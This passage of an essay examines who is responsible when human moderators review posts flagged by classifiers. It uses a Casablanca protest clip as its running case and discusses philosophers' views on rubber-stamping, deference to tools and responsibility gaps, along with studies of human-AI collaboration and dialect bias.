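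Wagner's liability criterion gives the wrong answer. He reasons that a person who carries heavy legal liability may be there simply to take the blame. By that test the editor, who answers for every edit, looks more like a rubber stamp than the moderator, whom hardly anyone sues. The moderator would look more like one if lost wages counted as liability, but Wagner specifies legal liability. Elsewhere in the article he offers a better principle, that people with more agency should accept more liability and people with little agency shouldn't have to bear much. The editor's responsibility is reasonable by that standard because she has a matching degree of control.

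Support affects whether someone can keep making good decisions for months more than whether she is making one today. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* surveyed 206 moderators worldwide, and 81 percent said their employer needed to do more for their mental health. The editor has no employer to support her, yet she plainly makes her own decisions.

For the agency criterion, Wagner requires both the authority to change a decision and regular use of it. He considers it highly likely that a person who very rarely disagrees with the machine has too little agency. But whether that follows depends on how often the machine is wrong. If its scores are accurate, a careful reviewer will reject about 17 of every 100 flags scored 0.83, and one who rejects only two has let through at least 15 wrongful removals. Among flags scored 0.99, rejecting one in 100 may be right. A low override rate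 is therefore evidence of rubber-stamping only when the machine makes noticeably more mistakes than the reviewer catches.

Wagner doesn't weight the criteria or say how many a system has to fail, so they can't settle a case where a system meets some and fails others. They are more useful as a list of things for an employer to fix. He hopes that if companies lost the legal benefits of a nominal human decision, they would give reviewers more time, training and authority.

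### Green on required oversight

Ben Green extends the argument to laws and policies that require a human reviewer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he objects that policymakers have assumed people can oversee algorithms effectively without examining whether they can. He concludes from research into how people behave in that role that they mostly can't.

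Green thinks these policies can therefore do harm. Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a tool that wrongly refuses 17 of every 100 applicants it flags. Legislators would never let the tool act alone, but they approve it on condition that a person checks every refusal, because they expect her to catch 15 of the 17 mistakes. If she catches only two, 15 people wrongly lose their benefits, and the agency is using a tool that the legislators would have rejected had they known. The reviewer also signed those 15 refusals, so she is the obvious person to blame for them.

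Green, quoted in Pluralistic, says that an emphasis on oversight allows governments and vendors "to have it both ways". They can promote an algorithm as better than people, then answer criticism by pointing to the people who check it. Even so, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, from the White House's policy framework to state legislation.

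Unlike governments, platforms don't generally need a legislature's approval to use a classifier. They do need users, advertisers and regulators to trust it, and human review can reassure them in the same way. Meta's 2026 announcement includes both of the claims Green describes, about better software and continuing human review. Both can be true, and making both isn't evasive. But it would be evasive to answer complaints about the software by pointing to reviewers who had no time to check it.

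Green's argument depends on the strength of his evidence that oversight fails. If reviewers with enough time and information catch most of a tool's mistakes, requiring that they get both would protect people, and the case against a nominal check would not apply to that requirement.

### Agency laundering

An organisation can also avoid responsibility without blaming any individual. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham give the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject. She has the power to do it herself but doesn't want to face the anger of its teachers. She appoints a committee of colleagues who she knows will abolish it, then tells the teachers that the committee decided.

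On their definition, an agent launders its agency when (1) it is morally responsible for some area, (2) it gives another process, person or entity a causal role there, (3) it attributes morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability, to what that other party does, (4) this obscures the extent of its own causal role, and (5) as a result it fails to account adequately for what happens in the area. The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. A chair who sets up the same committee because she believes in democratic government, and who expects the same result, hasn't laundered her agency, because she only has to explain appointing the committee.

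Rubel and colleagues apply the definition to Facebook's advertising system. In 2017 reporters at ProPublica found that advertisers could target more than 2,200 users in a category called "Jew hater", which software had generated from what users wrote in their profiles. The system flagged this audience as too small and suggested other categories to add. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company had never intended or anticipated such use. Rubel and colleagues don't dispute that, but they argue that her account was inadequate because Facebook needed to explain why it had chosen to sell advertising through an automated system with very little human supervision.

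The Casablanca clip can also fit the definition. The platform is responsible for removals, and it gives the classifier and the moderator causal roles in them. Suppose it tells the woman that "our team reviewed your post and found that it breaks our rules". This message implies that somebody watched the clip carefully, and it conceals the quota and the cut-offs that the platform chose, so she never gets an explanation of them. The platform then launders its agency through the moderator, which fits the definition because the other party can be a person.

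By contrast, a platform could write that software flagged the clip, that a reviewer spent ten seconds on it, and that the company accepts some mistakes to remove violent posts quickly. The woman might be even angrier, but the platform would at least have explained its choice. Rubel and colleagues make a related point about companies that say their machine-learning system was too opaque for anyone to foresee the harm. That excuse can itself be agency laundering, because somebody chose to release the system.

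### What moderators pay for mistakes

Moderators are rarely sued or named. SHARE Foundation's *Forgotten humans-in-the-loop* describes anonymity as the mainstream practice. In the Italian case over the assault video, the court convicted Google executives rather than lower-level staff. If blame means public condemnation or a lawsuit, most of it already goes to the company.

Moderators' mistakes put their wages and jobs at risk. Labor Notes' *TikTok Moderators Fight against Trauma and for a Union* quotes one who said that missing a 94 percent accuracy target meant losing bonuses, "or worse". The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) describes Álvaro, a moderator in Bogotá with a target of 900 videos a day. He could earn an extra 300,000 pesos a month on a base salary of 1.2 million if he met his targets for productivity, timekeeping and accuracy, but he said he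 usually earned close to the base. Moderators in Turkey who reviewed TikTok videos for the outsourcing company Telus also told the Bureau (2025) that they had strict accuracy targets. A 2020 report by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights found that disputes with quality-control reviewers took up moderators' time and soured the atmosphere at work.

These accounts show that moderators lose money over mistakes, but not how many of those mistakes began with a wrong flag. A moderator could also lose her bonus for overriding a flag that was right. So there is little evidence that companies penalise moderators specifically for the tool's errors, even though the arrangement makes it easy to do so.

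Unlike the moderator, a Wikipedia editor loses no wages for her mistakes, but they stay in the article's history under her username, and other editors can question her about them in public. If she keeps making them, she may lose rollback rights or be blocked. She is more exposed to personal criticism than the moderator, but the criticism is fairer because she had time to examine the edit and gets a chance to explain her decision.

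### Whether an organisation can be responsible

Some people object that a company acts only through people, so if the moderator isn't responsible for the removal, somebody else must be. Blaming "the platform" then looks like a way to avoid naming that person.

Philosophers disagree about whether groups can bear responsibility of their own. Rubel and colleagues think their account holds either way. We resent companies as well as individuals, and it seems plausible that a company can have reasons that others can ask for. If a company's responsibility is just that of its members, then some of those members laundered their agency.

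Responsibility for moderation can be traced roughly to particular people in the organisation. According to SHARE Foundation, board members decide the general rules and whether to use automated moderation, while engineers choose and maintain the algorithms. Somebody at the contractor or the platform also set the moderator's quota. Each can answer for a particular decision, and each could have changed more removals than the moderator could.

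The objection still has some force. The moderator is one of the people through whom the company acts, so this reply can't clear her of all blame if she had time to watch the clip. It may also be hard to blame anyone higher up, since an engineer may have set a sensible cut-off for one language before a manager applied it to another. But the company can answer for the result without settling who was to blame. It can restore the clip, explain the cut-off and change it, and no moderator can do all of that.

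### Whether reviewers would still take care

Others worry that if all the blame goes to the company, a moderator has no reason to watch the clip even when she has time.

Wagner's answer comes from a European Union regulation on reporting aviation incidents. It calls for a "just culture", in which organisations don't punish pilots and other front-line staff for actions and decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but can still punish gross negligence and wilful violations. Under a similar rule, a platform could discipline the moderator who had two minutes and didn't press play, but not the one who had ten seconds. Wagner's article supports this position, which is more moderate than moving all blame to the organisation.

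Existing penalties are also a poor way to encourage care, because an accuracy target gives moderators less reason to check the tool as the tool improves. A moderator who confirms every flag scored 0.83 without looking will miss the 94 percent target, so she has a reason to look. But if the tool improves until 97 percent of the flags in her queue are correct, she can beat the target by confirming them all without looking. Watching the clips would then take her time and gain her almost nothing.

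Having a real choice may matter more. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. A support system limited each person to six, four, two or one of the possible actions, and everyone could also reject what it offered. In the last emergency, the drone crashed no matter what they did. People with only one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, but they didn't hold the developer any more responsible, so in their own minds some of the responsibility belonged to no one.

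Faas and colleagues found that people with two actions to choose from felt about as responsible as people with six, but they warn that designers may be tempted to offer choices that aren't real. The finding could be good news for moderation, where reviewers often have two buttons. But a moderator with "confirm" and "reject" on her screen and no time to watch the clip might well feel responsible for a decision she was never able to make. The study used online volunteers with no real drone at stake and measured how responsible they felt, so it doesn't show whether that feeling would make a moderator more careful.

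A just culture also needs evidence of what the moderator could have done. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* suggests logging what an operator could see when approving a decision, as well as the decision itself. For the Casablanca clip, such a log would show whether the video had loaded, how much of it she played and how many seconds her quota allowed. An auditor could then tell carelessness from lack of time before docking her pay.

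## The view that following a good tool can be responsible

Following the tool may sometimes be responsible, although the views covered so far treat it as a failure and disagree about whose failure it is. Someone who checks a forecast to find out whether it will rain tomorrow would be foolish to overrule it because the evening sky looks clear to her. A moderator can have the same kind of reason to confirm a flag she would have rejected on her own, if she has good evidence that the tool classifies such posts better than she does.

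### Raz and Zagzebski on authority

This argument comes from political philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to somebody else's. His answer, the service conception, is roughly that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following it than by deciding for themselves. Its instructions then give them a *pre-emptive* reason, which replaces their own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them.

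In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Linda Zagzebski (2014) extends this from action to belief. If I judge conscientiously that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what you believe than by working it out myself, I should adopt your belief and stop weighing my own reasons, though I don't have to forget them. A driver who stops at a red light still knows that she is in a hurry, but she doesn't count that against stopping.

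For Zagzebski, "conscientiously" means using one's faculties as well as one can to get at the truth, so her view doesn't support a moderator who confirms flags out of boredom, however good the tool is. A moderator whose screen shows only "0.83" can't make the required judgement, because she needs to know how often such flags turn out to be wrong. The company has to collect those figures.

In a passage that Lackey quotes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), Raz also explains why it isn't enough to give the authority's opinion some extra weight. Suppose I make more mistakes than the authority. My error rate falls to its level when I side with it, but stays where it was when I still side against it, so I can match its record only by following it every time. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a green light flashes 75 percent of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats always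 choose green and are right 75 percent of the time, while people choose green about 75 percent of the time and are right only about 62 percent of the time.

Philosophers disagree about whether software can be an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that accurate predictions give an AI system genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that a system can be a source of authority without being an expert. Raz's argument about error rates doesn't depend on the answer, because it applies to anything that makes fewer errors than the person relying on it, including a thermometer.

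The size of the gap matters. Jäger (2022) says in *Epistemic Authority* that we wouldn't normally treat someone who is right 80 percent of the time as an authority over someone who is right 78 percent of the time. How large the gap must be depends on the subject and the stakes.

### A thousand flagged posts

An example with invented figures shows how accurate a reviewer can be by following the tool. The tool flags 1,000 posts, of which 900 break a rule and 100 do not. A reviewer who judges every post herself is right 85 percent of the time, both on posts that break a rule and on posts that don't.

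| Reviewer's own judgement | Post breaks a rule | Post is innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Breaks a rule" | 765 | 15 | 780 |
| "Innocent" | 135 | 85 | 220 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If she always follows the tool, she makes 100 errors, all of them wrongful removals. If she always follows her own judgement, she makes 150, because she leaves up 135 posts that break a rule and removes 15 that don't.

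The two policies differ only on the 220 posts that she thinks are innocent. Of these, 85 are innocent and 135 are guilty, so she is right to disagree with the tool about 39 percent of the time. This is lower than her overall accuracy of 85 percent because guilty posts outnumber innocent ones nine to one. Even a small share of mistakes about guilty posts outnumbers her correct judgments about innocent ones. If she overrode the tool on a random half of the 220, she would make about 125 errors, which illustrates Raz's point about half measures.

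If the reviewer's accuracy is *a*, overriding the tool whenever she disagrees saves 100*a* acceptable posts and leaves up 900(1 − *a*) that break the rules. If both kinds of error are equally bad, this does more good than harm only when *a* is above 90 percent. At 85 percent, she saves 85 acceptable posts and leaves up 135 that break the rules, so overriding does more good than harm only if a wrongful removal is more than 135/85, or about 1.6, times as bad as wrongly leaving a post up.

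That is a low bar. The platform in the Casablanca example treats a wrongful removal as 19 times as bad as a miss. If each miss counts as one unit of harm, always following the tool causes 100 × 19 = 1,900 units, while following the reviewer causes 15 × 19 + 135 = 420. By the platform's own values, the reviewer should therefore override the tool whenever she disagrees with it, even though she is less accurate.

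Where the errors do count equally, a reviewer makes the fewest by always agreeing with the tool. But she then corrects none of its 100 mistakes. The same 1,000 posts would have come down without her, so the company can't honestly present her as a check on the tool. It could instead say that it tested the tool, found it more accurate than its reviewers and let it decide.

A reviewer who always agrees with the tool also stops producing the evidence that would justify her agreement. If the platform treats her decisions as correct labels, its records will show 1,000 accurate flags out of 1,000, even if the tool gets worse next year. Someone has to judge at least a sample of posts independently, or no one will know whether the tool is still right 90 percent of the time.

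### Lackey's exceptions

Jennifer Lackey rejects pre-emption. Her simplest objection is that people would do as well as the rats if they kept their own reasons but gave the authority's opinion enough weight to override them every time. She adds that they could do better than the rats by following the authority except when they are certain it is wrong or find its opinion highly doubtful.

The example of the 1,000 posts shows this. Suppose the reviewer feels sure about 40 of the 220 posts on which she disagrees with the tool, and 32 of those 40 are innocent. If she overrides the tool on those 40 and follows it on the rest, she corrects 32 errors and makes eight new ones. The total is then 76 errors, compared with 100 if she always follows the tool and 150 if she always follows her own judgment. Raz's argument explicitly assumes that no other relevant information is available, but the reviewer's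 confidence is such information if it is reliable.

Zagzebski allows some exceptions. If your doctor prescribed 4,000 pills an hour for life, you could stop regarding her as an authority. Lackey replies that the advice seems outrageous only when you compare it with everything else you know, which pre-emption was supposed to exclude. She concludes that we should treat experts as advisers, as jurors do when they hear expert witnesses on both sides. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) defends a compromise in which experts are better treated as authorities under some conditions and as advisers under others.

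Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, proposes a rule for software close to Lackey's. Under this rule, people should by default defer to a system with a well-established advantage. They should hold back if the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they have reasons that the system plausibly didn't account for.

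The Casablanca clip probably meets several of these conditions. The training labels for Maghrebi Arabic were poor, and the score for violent footage may not have reflected the caption, which condemns the beating. The platform can deal with the first two conditions in advance, for instance by listing the dialects in which reviewers shouldn't rely on the score. But somebody has to examine the post to notice a reason the tool missed, such as the caption, and that takes much of the time that following the tool was meant to save.

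### Speed, consistency and disturbing material

Much of the practical case for relying on tools is that reviewers have little time. Facebook had about four million posts a month for each of its reviewers in mid-2023, according to figures in Lykouris and Weng's *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024). Reviewers who spend time confirming obvious flags have less time for doubtful ones.

Lykouris and Weng work out which posts should go to people. In their title, "deferring" means the software passing a case to a person, not a reviewer following the software. They would compare the harm expected from leaving a post to the software with the delay that reviewing it would cause for other posts, rather than rely on fixed score thresholds. A type of post that is clearly harmful on average can still deserve review if individual posts of that type vary widely. Violent footage is a plausible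 case, because some people post it to celebrate the violence and others to expose it. However, their model assumes that reviewers always see the truth about a post, so a platform can't use it to decide what to do with a reviewer who is wrong 15 percent of the time.

Another promised benefit is consistency. Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) say in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that enforcement becomes more consistent when models summarise long threads and draft explanations for reviewers. OpenAI advertised "more consistent labeling" from GPT-4, a claim that Tech Policy Press' *Using LLMs to Moderate Content* quotes and questions. The hope is reasonable, since two tired moderators may well treat the same joke differently.

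But platforms that choose different tools will get different results. Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a study of 1.3 million generated sentences, some of which used slurs in a friendly way. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Mistral moderation system treated the slurs as harmful whatever the context, while other systems seemed to judge each sentence by its overall sentiment. A tool can also make the same mistake about every similar post.

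Relying on tools can also spare people distress. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, cite research on the emotional labour of volunteer moderators as a reason to automate more of the work. A moderator who confirms a correct flag on a video of a killing without playing it doesn't have to see the killing, but only because she hasn't reviewed the video. Sparing her distress is therefore a much better reason to let an accurate tool remove such videos by itself than to have her confirm its flags.

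### Experiments on people working with AI

The invented reviewer does worse when she acts on her own judgement, and experiments suggest that this is common among people who are less accurate than their tools. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

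People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were more accurate than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a moderator does.

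One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the two together 69 percent. In classifying bird pictures, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone reached 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine. This would explain why the reviewers who most need help are the worst at using it selectively.

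Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a meta-analysis in which AI agents find the studies, extract the numbers and update the results as new studies appear. It covers only generative AI, and as of October 2026 it included 1,955 results from 420 papers. Much as in the earlier experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

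Both analyses support following the tool when it is clearly better, but results varied widely between experiments. The 2026 analysis also leaves out simple classifiers, which still do much of the flagging. A plain accuracy score treats wrongly removing a post and wrongly leaving one up as equally bad, and as the 1,000 posts show, this can reverse the conclusion about whether to follow the tool.

The newer analysis also found better results where people and AI divided up the work. This finding was exploratory and doesn't establish that the division caused the better results. Lai and colleagues had already tried a version of this division in moderation. In their study, 240 online workers chose keywords to identify comments on which they thought a model was trustworthy, rather than checking individual verdicts. The model then acted only on comments containing those words.

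When the model had learned from similar comments, this arrangement was more precise than either the model alone or hand-written keyword rules: a larger share of the comments it picked out were toxic. With a model trained on different data, it was more precise than the model alone but not the hand-written rules. People still followed the tool, but they had first judged where they should follow it. Lai and colleagues also mention that they once ran a version of their model without such limits in a Reddit community. Its moderators asked them to switch it off because it flagged too many harmless comments.

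### Errors that fall on particular groups

A tool that is right 90 percent of the time can still be wrong most of the time about some people's posts. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 flagged posts are in Maghrebi Arabic, and 60 of those are innocent, compared with 40 of the other 900. The tool is still right about 90 percent of the posts it flags, but it is wrong about 60 percent of the flagged Maghrebi Arabic posts and only about 4 percent of the rest.

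The tool makes 60 errors on those 100 posts, while a reviewer who speaks the dialect and is right 85 percent of the time would make 15. If she uses her own judgment on those posts and follows the tool on the other 900, the total falls from 100 errors to 55. So even someone who cares only about the number of errors has a reason to find out where the tool makes them.

Real tools do make more mistakes on some kinds of speech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than five million queries. The services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They also flagged too many posts that argued against hatred or used slurs reclaimed by the groups they target. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2025), Okpala and Cheng trained classifiers on labels from GPT-4 and Llama-3. The classifiers wrongly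 flagged tweets in African-American English more often than tweets in standard American English. When the labelling prompt mentioned the dialect, the language models labelled even more tweets in African-American English as hateful or abusive.

Other findings suggest the problem is narrower. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that one model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6 percent of those about other groups. The gap shrank to 3.6 percentage points when the sentences compared differed only in the group they named. Eight of GLM's 13 wrong flags on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs. *DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 disinformation detectors on 50 English dialects. On human-written text, a standard accuracy measure fell by only 1.4 to 3.6 percent on average, although some models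 failed badly. The researchers produced the dialect versions by applying grammatical rules to existing text, and these versions may be easier to classify than what people really write.

These results suggest that much of the unfairness comes from particular kinds of post. Reviewers can use this to decide when to stop deferring, though it doesn't help people who often write such posts. On reclaimed slurs, *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that models' agreement with human judgement was close to chance, so the models have no better record that would justify deferring to them. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* found that another model, MiniMax, misclassified 27 of 173 posts that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. A tool that removes the Casablanca clip makes a similar mistake, because it reacts to the violence and misses the condemnation.

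A reviewer also can't tell from a single accuracy figure what kind of mistakes a tool makes. In tests of Arabic sexism detection, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that models with similar overall scores could make opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Terra could flag neutral religious discussion of modesty, while smaller models trained for the task could miss sexism phrased as kindness. A reviewer who saw only their average scores wouldn't know to doubt GPT-5.6 Terra when it flags a post and the smaller models when they don't.

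### Giving the user a reason

Even if following the tool produced fewer errors for every group, the woman in Casablanca might still object that nobody had considered her clip. An example from Lackey helps explain why this matters. Matilda, a cancer specialist, has a day off when her patient Derek's test results arrive. A competent colleague reads them but only has time to tell her that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda passes this on to Derek. The diagnosis is true, and she knows it, but she can't answer any questions about it. Lackey thinks she shouldn't have asserted it as an expert, because an expert has to be able to respond to questions and challenges.

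A moderator who confirms a flag without watching the clip is in Matilda's position. The moderator can say the tool is right nine times in ten about flags like this one. That may be a good reason to believe the flag, but it doesn't tell the woman what was wrong with her video or give her a way to show that the tool made a mistake.

Software can now supply some of what is missing. Kath and colleagues describe models that draft explanations based on the platform's policy, and the woman would learn far more from a draft that cited the rule and the offending seconds of footage than from a form message. But a moderator who sends the draft without checking it against the clip still can't respond when the woman writes back that the caption condemns the beating.

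Defenders of following the tool can reply that not every removal calls for a conversation, since hardly anyone needs a person to explain why another copy of a fake investment advert came down. For posts like the clip, a platform could base the first decision on the tool's score and have a person consider any appeal. That would preserve most of the speed, but some protest footage would stay offline while people were still looking for it. The person handling the appeal would also have to watch the clip and read the caption. If the reviewer upholds the removal because the score is still 0.83, the woman's appeal has been decided on the same score that got her post removed.

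## The view that responsibility gets lost between people and tools

The moderator who handled the Casablanca clip relied on the classifier's score, and so did the person who decided the appeal. The engineers who built the classifier relied on reviewers to catch its mistakes, and the manager who set the quota relied on the engineers' accuracy figures. On this view, dividing a decision this way can leave a responsibility gap, because perhaps nobody had enough knowledge or control to deserve the blame.

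### Thompson's problem of many hands

This worry predates machine learning. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a modern government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and did so willingly, and to judge her excuses on their merits.

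In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), Thompson argues that this method finds more responsible people than one might expect if investigators describe the outcome narrowly enough. For example, even if nobody caused all the environmental damage from a huge oil spill, somebody skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. He also argues that an executive can be responsible without having foreseen which crew would neglect which procedure, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them.

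The same method works on the Casablanca clip. Perhaps nobody caused "the loss of protest footage from Morocco", but a manager sent 20-second clips to people who had ten seconds to judge them. She could easily have foreseen that moderators would confirm flags on clips they hadn't watched, though she couldn't have foreseen this particular removal.

Thompson accepts that even after investigators have given everyone their share of the blame, the harm from a disaster may be larger than all the shares put together.

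### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, listed the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updated the four barriers for machine learning.

Software involves many hands at several levels. Often no one at a company is in charge of all the development decisions, separate teams write separate parts, and each program depends on other programs and on hardware. Machine learning adds the people who choose the data, train the model and monitor it afterwards. Many developers also start from a model that another company has trained. If a platform did this for its violence classifier and bought its Arabic labels from a contractor, the error in the clip's score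 could have come from any of the three companies.

Nissenbaum's next barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as natural hazards that nobody can help. Cooper and colleagues point out that this excuse has become more plausible because a statistical model will get some cases wrong. For example, if a system for detecting skin cancer has an expected accuracy of 94 percent and achieves it, its developers can call every missed tumour an expected error. A platform could likewise say, correctly, that about 17 wrong flags in every 100 are normal at a score of 0.83, but people at the platform chose to act on flags with that error rate.

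Blaming the computer is another barrier. Nissenbaum compares it to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues notice that a company can alternate between this excuse and the previous one. If the public won't accept a wrong decision as part of the model's normal error rate, the company can call it a bug. If the public rejects that too, the company can say the model is working as specified.

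The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies defend their property rights but disclaim liability in their terms of service, including for moderation decisions. They can also refuse access to outside auditors by claiming that their systems are trade secrets. The woman in Casablanca therefore can't find out where her clip's score came from, and she would have trouble holding anyone liable for the mistake even if she could.

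All four barriers hide or protect responsible people, but none is evidence that nobody was responsible. Cooper and colleagues make the same point about harms from borrowed models, calling tracing those harms "an addressable technical challenge".

### Matthias's argument, premise by premise

Andreas Matthias made the stronger claim that sometimes there really is nobody. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary devices, where a manual (or common knowledge) tells the user what to expect. If someone using a candle in the normal way burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because no user expects candles to explode. Matthias argues that learning machines break this arrangement:

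1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. Programmers used to write every instruction and could check each one. People who train a neural network can't read what it has learned and can only infer it from tests.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends increasingly on what it encounters in use, which its makers can't predict.
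4. A machine that must adapt to new situations has to keep learning while it works, so it also has to make mistakes while it works.
5. In a growing number of situations people can't supervise the machine, either in principle (it may have more information than they do, or be too fast) or for economic reasons.
6. Society can't do without these machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

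Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and that blaming somebody anyway would be unjust. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

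Moderation tools fit the second premise, because nobody can tell from a classifier's weights why it produced a given result. They fit the fourth less well. Classifiers do learn from reviewers' decisions, but engineers can test a retrained version before they release it, as Meta says it does, whereas the lift changed while nobody was checking.

The fifth premise holds for posts that software deletes by itself, since no workforce could read billions of items a day, but not for posts in a reviewer's queue, where a person is already supposed to be supervising. Matthias considers a similar arrangement for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas. He rejects having an expert confirm each diagnosis because the machine is meant for places without experts, and nobody would need it if an expert were available. Platforms, by contrast, use the software and the reviewer together. When supervision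 is impossible only "for economic reasons", somebody has usually decided how much to spend on it.

The first premise matters most. Matthias denies that knowing a machine's error rate is enough to make people responsible for its errors. If 97 percent of lifts run close to their best, he says, that doesn't rule out a particular error, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible. This amounts to the strict standard of foresight that Vargas and Zimmerman defend. On Fischer and Tognazzini's looser standard, a manager who knows that about 17 in 100 flags are wrong knows enough to be responsible for acting on them. If the looser standard is right, much of Matthias's responsibility gap closes.

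### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias was writing about blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) calls his problem the *culpability gap* and distinguishes it from three others.

A *moral accountability gap* opens when people can't explain their own decisions to each other. One example is a doctor who can't tell a patient how her diagnostic software reached its result. A moderator who can say only that the tool gave a clip a score of 0.83 has the same difficulty, even if she was right to remove the clip.

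A *public accountability gap* exists when citizens can't get an explanation from public bodies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci draw on research into welfare offices and similar agencies, where officials who met the public used to have considerable discretion. When agencies automated decisions, much of that discretion moved to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. Facebook isn't a public agency, but the power to decide there has also shifted from the person looking at the post towards the person choosing the cut-off.

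The remaining gap, in *active responsibility*, concerns duties to prevent harm. Some people don't know they have such a duty, and others know but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. One example is a manager who believes her only job is to clear the queue faster. The gap can exist before anything has gone wrong.

The distinction matters because fixing one gap may leave another open. A platform could explain its decisions fully and accurately to every user and still have nobody who deserves blame for a mistake. It could also dismiss the manager at fault without explaining the decision to the user.

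Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also reject Matthias's idea that learning machines created the culpability gap. They argue that bureaucracies and companies already produced such gaps, and that AI adds new versions of them. Davies's bumped passenger, for instance, would have had nobody to blame even if the airline had used paper bookings.

### The case against the gap

AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* replies to Matthias with the history of lifts. About a century ago, human operators opened the doors and worked the lever. According to AI Futures, nobody complained of a responsibility gap when automatic lifts replaced them. Responsibility moved to the manufacturer for bad design, the building's owner for bad maintenance, or the passenger for misuse. But those lifts followed fixed instructions, unlike Matthias's lift, which rewrites its own. The history shows only that removing the operator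 doesn't create a gap by itself, and the critics need to show more than that.

Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges people who believe in these gaps to say more precisely when one occurs and why it would be a problem. His demand for precision is hard to meet. Suppose a firm buries 100 barrels of waste knowing that about 17 will leak. It is responsible for the leaks even though it didn't know which barrels would fail. It isn't obvious why a platform that expects 17 mistakes should be less responsible because software makes them.

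Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a gap would matter because people who can always avoid blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to get compensation. Königs thinks such worries about consequences can be answered. In moderation he may well be right, because a platform can correct a mistake without first finding someone to blame. The woman in Casablanca would probably not lose much from having nobody to blame if the platform corrected its mistake.

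Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that technology creates a gap at all. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, he describes moral responsibility as a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies. We can do some of this with a classifier by examining its outputs, correcting it or taking it out of service. But a classifier has no reasons of its own to give and can't regret the removal. Correcting it repairs the system but doesn't give the woman an answer, so a person still has to answer her.

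Another reply, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute to the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, is that the gap exists but is acceptable. Simpson and Müller observe that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. Society tolerates this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions and made the risk as low as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while nobody has settled what it means for AI. That uncertainty is greater in moderation than in bridge-building because people disagree about which posts should come down.

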